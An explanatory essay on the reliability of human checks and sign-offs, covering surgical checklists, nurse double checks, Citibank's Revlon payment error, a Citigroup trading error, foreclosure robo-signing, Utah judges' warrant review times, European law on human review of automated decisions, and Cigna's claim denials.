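The explanation also requires that patients do better when teams use the checklist properly. In a Dutch hospital discussed by Urbach and colleagues, teams fully completed it in 39% of operations. Compared with before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower when it was fully completed, about the same when it was partly completed and 57% higher when it was not used. The checklist is very unlikely to have caused the extra deaths among patients whose teams never used it. More likely, staff skipped it when they were rushing a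 very sick patient into surgery, which would also make completed checklists look more effective than they were.

Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout (2016), in *Surgical checklist implementation project*, studied surgery at five UK hospitals and adjusted outcomes for patients' risks. The odds of a complication were over 40% lower when teams completed the whole checklist, which they did in 62% of cases. Low-risk patients did not seem to benefit. This is better evidence, though teams that finish their checklists may also be more careful in ways that no adjustment captures.

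A randomised trial would deal with that problem. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran one in Norway with a *stepped-wedge* design, in which groups start using the checklist in random order. But comparing the checklist with no checklist doesn't directly test Leape's explanation. To test it, researchers could assign some hospitals a mandate alone and others a mandate with team training, then use recordings to measure how each group used the list. If Leape is right, the trained group should have fuller conversations and fewer deaths or complications. If the conversations improved but the patients did no better, that would count against his explanation.

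Without such a test, the checklist's supporters can blame any disappointing result on poor use. Even if Leape is right, the Ontario result matters to governments because the province mandated the checklist and published the hospitals' own figures, and this policy brought no clear improvement. WHO (2009) lists training, coaching and continuing feedback among the conditions for success, but Ontario did not require formal team training before hospitals began to report.

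### Independent and primed double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The benefit depends on how the second nurse does it.

Suppose a child weighing 14 kg needs 10 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 140 mg. The syrup contains 20 mg per millilitre, so the right dose is 7 ml. The first nurse misreads the label as 10 mg per millilitre and draws up 14 ml. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription, the child's weight and the label. She gets 7 ml, and the nurses notice that their doses differ.

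In a *primed* check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "140 mg, so that's 14 ml." The second nurse then knows the expected answer, so she may see 14 ml in the syringe and agree without looking at the label. Both nurses sign the chart after either kind of check.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how often each kind of double-check occurred in a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded each check as it happened. The seven observers had nursing or pharmacy qualifications, according to *Let me double check or maybe let me not*, an article from Westbrook's research centre, PCHSS. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the dose given with the patient's medical record to find errors.

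Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Kind of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The hospital could truthfully have reported that two nurses checked more than 93% of these doses, even though the second nurse worked independently for only one dose in a hundred.

Where policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher). The study found no benefit from primed checks but can't rule out a modest one, partly because so few doses went without a double check. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell much about whether they work.

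Policy did not require a double check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for because something worries them. Or careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway. The study did not assign checks at random, so it can't separate these explanations.

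Each double check in Westbrook's hospital took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. If double checks had taken as long there, preventing one error would have required about 124 hours. That might be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at twice the dose, but probably not for a mild painkiller.

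It remains unclear how much better independent checks are. A systematic review summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors compared with single ones. Most of the studies comparing the two did not define independence or measure whether nurses checked independently, so they may have tested mostly primed checks.

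Simulations give some idea of how errors get past two people. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but didn't notice it. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step.

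## Banking: three-person payment approval, overridden warnings and mass-signed affidavits

Banks guard against mistakes in large payments much as hospitals guard against dosing errors, by having a second person check the first person's work. Citibank also required a third person for some payments. In August 2020, three people there approved a payment that sent out about $894 million by mistake.

### The Revlon payment

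In 2016, the cosmetics company Revlon took out a seven-year, $1.8 billion loan from a group of lenders. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. When Citibank later sued to recover a payment it had made by mistake, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal trial court in New York established in detail what had happened. The Second Circuit appeals court adopted his account almost word for word in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022).

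On 11 August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon had to pay them the interest they had earned so far, and for convenience it decided to pay all the other lenders their interest too, about $7.8 million in total. Revlon did not intend to repay any of the principal, the loan itself.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay the interest to the lenders, while staff directed the principal to an internal "wash account". Staff therefore entered a routine interest payment as a repayment of about $894 million, and had to stop nearly all of it from leaving the bank.

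By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank. Judge Furman found that staff had to set three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, to the wash account to keep the principal at the bank. The bank's instructions listed all three.

Citibank called its approval procedure "six-eye" because three people looked at each transaction:

- The *maker* entered the payment in Flexcube.
- The *checker*, who managed the maker's team, reviewed and verified the entry.
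- The *approver*, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, made the final check.

The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, but handled only Citibank's business. The maker set the PRINCIPAL field to the wash account and left the other two fields unchanged. All three people believed this was enough.

Before releasing the money, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue or stop. The warning gave no amount and did not distinguish interest from principal. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so he continued. Flexcube then sent the lenders about $902 million.

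These approvals were a real check for some kinds of fault but nominal for others. If the maker had put the wrong account in the PRINCIPAL field, the checker or the approver might well have noticed. But neither would have rejected a payment because FRONT and FUND were unset, since they didn't know that those fields mattered.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others refused to return the rest, which was more than $500 million. Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so the lenders had received far more than they could have sold their loans for.

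In February 2021, Judge Furman let the lenders keep the money under a New York rule that protects some creditors when someone repays a debt by mistake. He thought it would have been almost irrational for them to think a bank like Citibank had sent nearly a billion dollars by accident. The appeal court overturned his judgment in September 2022, holding that the rule did not apply because the loan was not due for another three years and the lenders had notice of the mistake. The appeal did not change the findings about how the three people had approved the payment.

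### What a second or third check adds

Suppose a checker catches 80% of faulty payments. Out of 100 faulty payments, 20 get past him. A second checker, who also catches 80%, then looks at those 20. If they are no harder for her to catch than other faulty payments, she catches 16. Four get through, so the two checkers together catch 96%.

To put this as a formula, write *m*₁ for the share of faults that the first checker misses, and *m*₂ for the share of *those* faults that the second checker also misses. Then:

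combined detection rate = 1 − *m*₁ × *m*₂

If the checks are independent, the formula gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But if both people miss the same faults, the second checker misses everything the first missed, so *m*₂ is 1. The result is then 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.80, the same as with one checker.

Most pairs of checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10 of the 100 faults are of a kind that nobody on the team can recognise, and that each checker catches 80 of the other 90. Each still has a detection rate of 80%. Both miss the 10 unrecognisable faults and, if their other misses are independent, about one more:

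| Faults that every checker misses | One check | Two checks | Three checks | Limit with more checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 10 in 100 | 80% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 90% |
| 20 in 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If everyone on a team overlooks the same kind of error, adding checkers from that team won't help. At Citibank, all three people overlooked the unset fields, so their approval was no better than one person's. The procedure may have caught other faults, such as mistyped amounts, for years, but the court's findings contain no detection rates for them.

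The Revlon payment also shows why having a second person redo the work from scratch may not be enough. In the earlier example of a child's medicine, a second nurse who calculates the dose herself can catch a misread label. But if Citibank's checker had entered the whole transaction himself, he would presumably also have set only the PRINCIPAL field, and the two entries would have matched.

A better check would have compared the outgoing total with the money Revlon had just sent Citibank for the interest, about $7.8 million. Flexcube was about to send out more than a hundred times as much. Someone who had never heard of the FRONT and FUND fields could have noticed that discrepancy if the software displayed the total, but the warning on the checker's screen did not include it.

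American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate. Automation could remove the need to set three fields by hand. But if a programmer shared the team's belief about the PRINCIPAL field, the automated version would make the same mistake every time.

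### The $58 million order that became $444 billion

The group's London trading business, Citigroup Global Markets, already had many automated checks when a trader made a typing error worth hundreds of billions of dollars on 2 May 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees their safety and soundness, both investigated and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

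The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system had one field for the basket's value and another for its quantity, in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created orders for 349 different stocks worth $444 billion in total.

The trader checked the size before continuing, but looked at only one of the fields that displayed it. That field was supposed to multiply the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

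Without the price feed, this check could not have revealed the mistake, because the screen would have shown any number typed into the quantity field with a minus sign in front of it. The trader was comparing the entry with itself, although the result looked like an independent calculation.

A pop-up then appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and reading the rest would have meant scrolling through about 39 more screens. According to the PRA, 65 were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can override. The pop-up mixed the two kinds and offered two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override all the soft warnings. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

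Reading the whole list might have been less useful than it sounds. A soft warning about the total value of the basket was at the very bottom, and because of the missing price data it contained no figure. It read: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" is the total value of a basket.)

Most of the other soft warnings contained useful information. They concerned single-share orders that were worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30% of the share's normal daily trading. Someone who expected 349 orders to total $58 million could have become suspicious after reading just one warning that an order exceeded $50 million. The design made it hard to read all the warnings, but it can't fully explain why the trader didn't act on any of them.

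It also cannot explain why the trader clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which asked for confirmation of the orders that remained after the hard blocks removed 58. This pop-up was short and gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The orders then went to an electronic trading system, which had further controls. The FCA traced what became of them:

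| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
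| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trading system sold less than 1% of what it had accepted, mainly because it was designed to spread each order over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

The firm also had people watching for such errors. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade. The trader had found the mistake while checking a colleague's booking in a different system.

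### What the regulators blamed

The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed" and criticised the firm for letting traders override all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. But it considered the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value more important. The firm's New York desk had used such a block since May 2013, and in London it would have cancelled the entire order. The firm did have a hard limit on the order for each share, but at $2 billion it was too high to be effective.

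The firm's internal auditors had found in August 2020 that nobody in part of its European share-trading business monitored whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. After a smaller incident that November, a trader on the desk that later made the $444 billion error said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The PRA concluded that traders could easily click through the pop-ups. They may well have got into the habit because the warnings were frequent and had harmless causes.

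The firm paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA, each reduced by 30% because it settled. It did not dispute the FCA's findings. Within two weeks of the trade, it had introduced a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion and cut the limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million.

A hard block is more reliable than a pop-up because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But its limit has to be high enough to let through the largest legitimate orders. A $58 million basket entered as $3.9 billion, 67 times too large, would still pass the new limit on baskets. The firm therefore still needs warnings that traders will read, and forcing them to scroll through 40 screens seems unlikely to make them read. A single line comparing the basket's value with the trader's usual orders would probably work better, although the short confirmation in 2022 shows that people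 can ignore a clear figure too.

### Signing foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender must go to court before it can take a borrower's home. If the facts seem clear, the lender can ask for a *summary judgment*, a decision without a trial. It supports the request with an affidavit, a written statement that someone swears is true. The judge relies on this statement instead of courtroom testimony.

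After the housing crash, mortgage companies needed affidavits in huge numbers, and some employees signed them so quickly that people called them *robo-signers*. The best-known was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage. On 7 June 2010, a lawyer for a homeowner in Maine questioned him under oath about how he worked. The transcript, the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), makes it possible to compare what the affidavits required with what he did:

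| What the affidavit stated or required | What Stephan testified |
|---|---|
| He had custody and control of the loan's records | He could look at the company's computer system, but had no control over it and held no paper files |
| A true copy of the loan note was attached | He did not check whether the exhibits were attached, or inspect them |
| The borrower owed the stated amounts | He compared the main figures with the computer system "in general terms" |
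| He signed in front of a notary | His staff took the document to a notary after he had signed it |

He read the figures, the due date and the borrower's name, and considered whether he had the authority to sign. He agreed that he did not know whether anything else in an affidavit was true, although he knew that judges relied on these documents.

Some reports went slightly further than his testimony. The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* said he had admitted that he never read the paperwork, but he insisted that he checked the numbers on every summary judgment affidavit. That check could have caught a lawyer's typing error, but not an error in the computer system itself. If someone had failed to credit a borrower's payment, the affidavit and the system would have shown the same wrong balance. Stephan did not know how GMAC ensured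 that its payment data were accurate.

He relied on GMAC's outside lawyers to make sure the documents were correct. The lawyers prepared the affidavits and sent them to him to swear to. His staff printed the documents, filled in blanks and stamped his name on them, but did not verify the information. A judge who saw a lawyer's filing and a sworn signature could easily have thought two people had checked the facts.

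### How long each document could have taken

Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and that about 400 arrived each day. He had earlier estimated 10,000 a month. At 400 a day, he would have 72 seconds for each document if he did nothing else for eight hours.

He also testified that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At that rate, all 400 documents would have taken between 33 and 67 hours. Even at five minutes each, he could have signed at most 96 in an eight-hour day. His estimate could be right if these affidavits made up less than a quarter of the documents and he spent hardly any time on the rest, which included deeds and mortgage assignments.

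One person could not have read that many documents properly, but GMAC could have assigned more people to read them. If each document took five to ten minutes, as he estimated, GMAC would have needed five to nine full-time signers. His team already had 14 other employees, but none of them had the authority to sign. GMAC had assigned far more staff to preparing the documents than to checking them.

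Stephan's pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company policy, so personal greed is an unlikely explanation. His training had consisted of three days beside another team leader, with no written materials. As in the Robodebt case, the organisation set the pace of work.

Other companies worked similarly. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes an employee of Chase, another large bank, who lacked personal knowledge of the documents she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". That would be a reasonable basis for a manager's approval if the staff had done the checking, but an affidavit is meant to give the court the word of someone who knows the facts personally.

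### Accurate figures and false statements

GMAC apologised but described the problem as procedural. In a statement printed in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company said it believed the affidavits were factually accurate and that its internal review had so far found no errors in details such as the loan balance. It said the faults were that signers lacked direct personal knowledge and had not signed in front of a notary.

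Most of the borrowers may have owed the money, but as with Paul's payment requests in the first section, we can infer little from that about how well their cases were checked. Courts ask for evidence in every case because they can't know in advance which borrowers don't owe the money. Even if every balance was right, Stephan had still sworn that he had custody and control of records he could only view on a screen.

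Some signers apparently knew that their statements were false, although a false statement of this kind doesn't prove that the signer meant to deceive. Peter Ticktin, a lawyer defending 3,000 homeowners, collected 150 depositions from bank employees. According to the Star-Advertiser's *'Robo-signers' were no experts*, several admitted that they knew they were lying when they signed, while others could not define the word "affidavit". Ticktin had an interest in finding the worst examples, so his collection can't show how common either group was.

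The affidavits' detailed wording did not slow the signers down and had little effect until a lawyer asked Stephan about it under oath. His employer, by then renamed Ally, halted evictions in 23 states after his testimony became known.

In 2012, Ally and the four other largest mortgage servicers reached the National Mortgage Settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required signers to base their affidavits on a personal review of reliable evidence, and to sign in front of a notary where the law required it. The companies had to employ enough people and give them reasonable time to verify what they signed, and could no longer pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. The rule about time directly addressed Stephan's situation, though the pay rule would not have affected him.

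### Why the three failures need different remedies

Extra staff would have helped GMAC because the work was simple and there was too much of it. Extra approvers would have done little for the Revlon payment unless they knew something the first three did not. Citibank needed either an approver who understood all three fields or a check that did not depend on understanding them.

A hard block would have stopped the London trade, and a similar limit might have stopped the Revlon payment if it had prevented the bank from sending lenders more than the borrower had paid in. Such controls would have helped much less with the affidavits, because software can reject a document with a missing exhibit but can't give the signer personal knowledge of a loan.

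A second person might have caught the London error, because a total of $196 billion would look strange to almost anyone who had not just typed the order. But if that person also had to approve hundreds of harmless pop-ups a day, they would have had the same problem as Stephan at GMAC, with too many approvals to check each one properly.

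## Courts and public bodies: search warrants and human sign-off on automated decisions

Judges also rely on affidavits when the police ask for a search warrant. In the United States, the judge decides whether an officer's affidavit establishes *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The suspect takes no part and usually doesn't know about the request. A prosecutor sometimes reads the application first, but the judge is the only neutral reader.

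In Utah, officers submit nearly all warrant applications through an electronic system, which records when a judge opens each one and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these records to measure how long judges spent on 33,465 applications.

### How the researchers timed the judges

The study covers March 2017 to January 2020 and includes 119 judges and more than 3,200 officers. Its data came from two state agencies. The Department of Public Safety refused to release its timestamps at first, but released them on appeal. The timestamps show, to the second, when the officer submitted the application, when the judge first opened it and decided on it, and when the officer served the warrant.

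De Figueiredo and colleagues got the text from the courts' database, downloading the files one by one because the database prohibits automatic downloading. They used software to extract the words and matched each document to its timestamps using the warrant's identification number.

The time when a judge first opens an application matters most, because without it an hour in the queue would look like an hour of review. The researchers know of no other state that records this time.

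Utah does not keep the text of denied or withdrawn applications for long, so the researchers could measure length only for approved ones. The clock keeps running if a judge takes a phone call or edits the warrant, so the recorded time is normally the most the judge could have spent. But some judges said the software had thrown them out mid-review, which would make the recorded time too short if the clock restarted. The researchers found no sign of this, but conceded that their data probably wouldn't reveal it.

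| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 |

Judges approved over 93% of warrant applications on first submission and 98% eventually, since officers can revise and resubmit them. About one review in ten took a minute or less.

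Warrant reviews were already fast before the electronic system. In a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, observers attended 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median review time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and do so quickly if everything looks normal. That is plausible, but some of the extra time must have gone into writing the reason for the denial, because the measured time includes that step.

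### Why review times are better evidence than the approval rate

As with Ruth and Paul's payment requests, the 98% approval rate means little without the base rate of faults, which the researchers could not measure. Review times can be informative even when that base rate is unknown.

Suppose two judges each receive a 500-word affidavit and a 2,000-word one. The first reads both in full at 250 words a minute, which takes two minutes and eight minutes. The second spends a minute on each, glancing only at the opening page. If both applications are sound, both judges will approve everything, but only the first will take longer over the longer affidavit. The main advantage of comparing reading time with document length is that we can do it without knowing which applications were faulty.

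de Figueiredo and colleagues measured the link between length and time with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if time rises with length in a perfectly straight line. For approved warrants, it was 0.069. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in review times that length accounts for, about 0.5%.

The coefficient probably understates the link, because a few very long reviews can distort this kind of correlation and the data contain many. The researchers removed reviews of more than 60 hours, but the longest remaining approval still took 43 hours, presumably because the judge left the file open. Such delays are unrelated to the length of the affidavit.

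Medians are much less sensitive to forgotten files. The study gives the median length and review time for warrants that involve a single type of crime. Dividing one by the other gives a rough reading speed:

| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median review time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
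| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The table leaves out pure drug warrants, of which there were only 31. Vice affidavits were about twice as long as motor vehicle ones, and judges took nearly twice as long to review them. This suggests that judges spent longer reading longer affidavits, although the researchers describe most of the review times as relatively similar. They also found a statistically significant link between length and review time after controlling for other factors, so the claim that length made no difference is too strong.

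The researchers compared the time judges spent on each approved warrant with reading speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute. In a substantial share of cases, the judge could not have finished the affidavit even at 650. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, and around 600 is the pace of someone scanning a page for a particular word.

The study concludes that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. This figure depends on how fast we think a judge can read. The median approved affidavit had 979 words and the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds, which implies about 346 words a minute, a quick pace that an experienced judge might manage. Reviews that would have required more than 650 words a minute are much harder to defend.

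### Innocent explanations

Careful drafting by the police could explain the high approval rate, since officers know roughly what judges require and the system gives them templates. But it can't explain a review that was too short for the judge to read the affidavit, because the judge would have to read it to know it was well drafted.

Many of the judges said that some warrants are simple. Warrants for a blood test after a drink-driving arrest are often identical apart from the names, date and place, and alcohol disappears from the blood while the officer waits. Judges approved the 6,256 drink-driving warrants faster, in a median of one minute and 58 seconds. The median for the other approvals was three minutes and 11 seconds, only 21 seconds more than for all approvals.

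Judges may also skip the parts of an affidavit that rarely matter, such as the standard introduction and the officer's qualifications, so the researchers trained a language model to pick out the facts, which make up about half of a typical affidavit. The correlation between the length of the facts and the review time was 0.066, which is almost the same as the first coefficient but has the same weakness.

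This explanation is stronger than the correlation suggests. The median affidavit had 465 words of facts, which an average adult could read in about two minutes, so a judge who went straight to the facts could have read them properly in a typical review. But the researchers found that many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read even the facts in full.

Officers sometimes submit several nearly identical applications, for example for different members of a gang, and a judge who has read one can reasonably hurry through the others. To test whether this lowered the median review time, the researchers removed every affidavit that closely resembled another. The median fell by about 12 seconds instead of rising. But the test also removed the first affidavit in each group, which a judge would have had to read in full, so the result is inconclusive.

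Experience would let judges read faster than the public, and experienced legal readers skim with more purpose than novices. But experience can't easily explain why some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district, or why some were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant.

The total amount of reading was also fairly small. Each judge received an average of about 281 applications in nearly three years, which comes to 14 hours at three minutes each. Doubling the time per application would have added another 14 hours. Finding that time is still difficult, because applications arrive in bursts and a judge on call may also have to deal with arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, some of them late at night.

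The researchers also read a random sample of approved warrants and 40 that judges had approved within a minute. Several were unconstitutionally vague, lacked corroborating evidence or contained important errors. Faulty applications therefore got through, but we can't tell how often judges catch them, because nobody can examine the applications they turned down. The 2,195 denials show that not all the judges were signing blindly.

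Even a close reading may not catch a lie in a warrant application. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor while carrying out a search warrant at her home. The judge had reportedly signed five "no-knock" warrants, which let police enter without announcing themselves, within 12 minutes. Later investigations found that officers had lied to obtain the warrant. A slower reading might have raised doubts about whether a no-knock entry was justified, but a judge who has only an affidavit can't easily tell a plausible lie from the truth.

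### When European law counts a human decision

For a search warrant, a judge reviews a request written by a person. In many other decisions, software recommends a result and an employee signs it. European law gives people extra rights when a decision is fully automated, so courts and regulators have had to decide whether the employee's signature makes the decision a human one.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view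 and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough, a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

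The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and banks made the final loan decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A bank employee's signature therefore does not necessarily keep the process outside Article 22.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

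Drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to find out how the companies' software made decisions about them. Several had lost access to the Uber app after Uber accused them of fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the group of cases on 4 April 2023.

Uber argued that these dismissals were human decisions. It said its software flagged suspicious activity, but staff on a specialist risk team investigated and decided whether to deactivate the account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

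The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. Article 22 therefore applied, and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

In the Ola case, the company's software scored how likely each driver was to commit fraud and built profiles of drivers' earnings, which it used to allocate rides. The court treated this as automated decision-making too.

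Uber's staff may have examined some cases carefully, but the company did not produce enough detail to prove it. It would have needed to show what the reviewing employee had looked at and why that person was competent to judge it. A record with only the employee's name and the date of the decision would not have helped much.

### The UK and the EU AI Act

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from *profiling*, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts.

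The new rules took effect in February 2026. They are looser than the EU's because they let organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation can avoid the safeguards by showing that a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so it still has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do.

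Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

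Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although there are exceptions in policing and border control. If the second person only sees that the first has agreed, the verification isn't separate and resembles the primed checks in Westbrook's hospital.

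Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Four conditions for a meaningful decision

The wording of these rules differs, but they point to similar conditions:

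- *Authority*: the reviewer can change or reject the result. The GDPR guidelines and the AI Act both require this.
- *Competence*: the reviewer understands the subject and the system's weaknesses. Uber lost partly because it could not demonstrate this.
- *Evidence*: the reviewer can see the information that could show the result to be wrong, and not only the result. The GDPR guidelines refer to all the relevant data.
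- *Time*: the reviewer has long enough to use that information. None of the European texts sets a minimum, but a reviewer without enough time cannot consider all the relevant data.

All four conditions are necessary for a meaningful check, but meeting them doesn't prove that one took place. Utah judges can refuse a warrant, have the affidavit in front of them, and could usually have taken longer to review it. Most know the law well, though some have no law degree (those with one were less likely to approve). The short reviews are a problem because the judges seem not to have used their opportunity to check. An organisation that appoints qualified people and gives them an override button has therefore shown only that they could have checked its decisions.

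An employee may also have formal authority to reject the computer's answer but miss a target each time she does, which leaves her less free to reject it than her job description suggests. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme worked under similar pressure.

### Cigna's bulk denials

A dispute over Cigna, a large American health insurer, shows how the conditions work in practice. European law does not apply, but the plaintiffs make much the same complaint as the Uber drivers. The doctors' approvals allowed Cigna to refuse payment.

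Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review bills for certain tests and treatments. Software compared the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's policy did not list the diagnosis as a reason for the procedure, the claim went to one of the company's medical directors, who are doctors, to approve the denial.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents and interviews that the doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. The lawsuit that followed alleges that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which would total about 100 hours.

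Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) repeats a claim that one medical director rejected 60,000 insurance claims in a month. If that is true, the director could have spent an average of at most 9.6 seconds on each in a 160-hour working month, even with no other duties. This estimate doesn't depend on the disputed average of 1.2 seconds per claim.

Cigna rejects this account. According to a statement quoted by Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The company set out its defence more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed with the court:

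| Condition | Plaintiffs' account | Cigna's account |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Doctors rubber-stamped the software's denials | Doctors approved a denial only if they agreed, and could reverse it on appeal |
| Competence | Software made the medical decision | Medical directors made it, guided by evidence-based policies |
| Evidence | Doctors did not open patients' files | Doctors reviewed the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim |
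| Time | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | The figure is inaccurate |

Cigna did not give its own figure for the time in that filing. It also argued that the 1.2-second figure would not support the plaintiffs' case even if it were correct, because the policies let doctors work efficiently.

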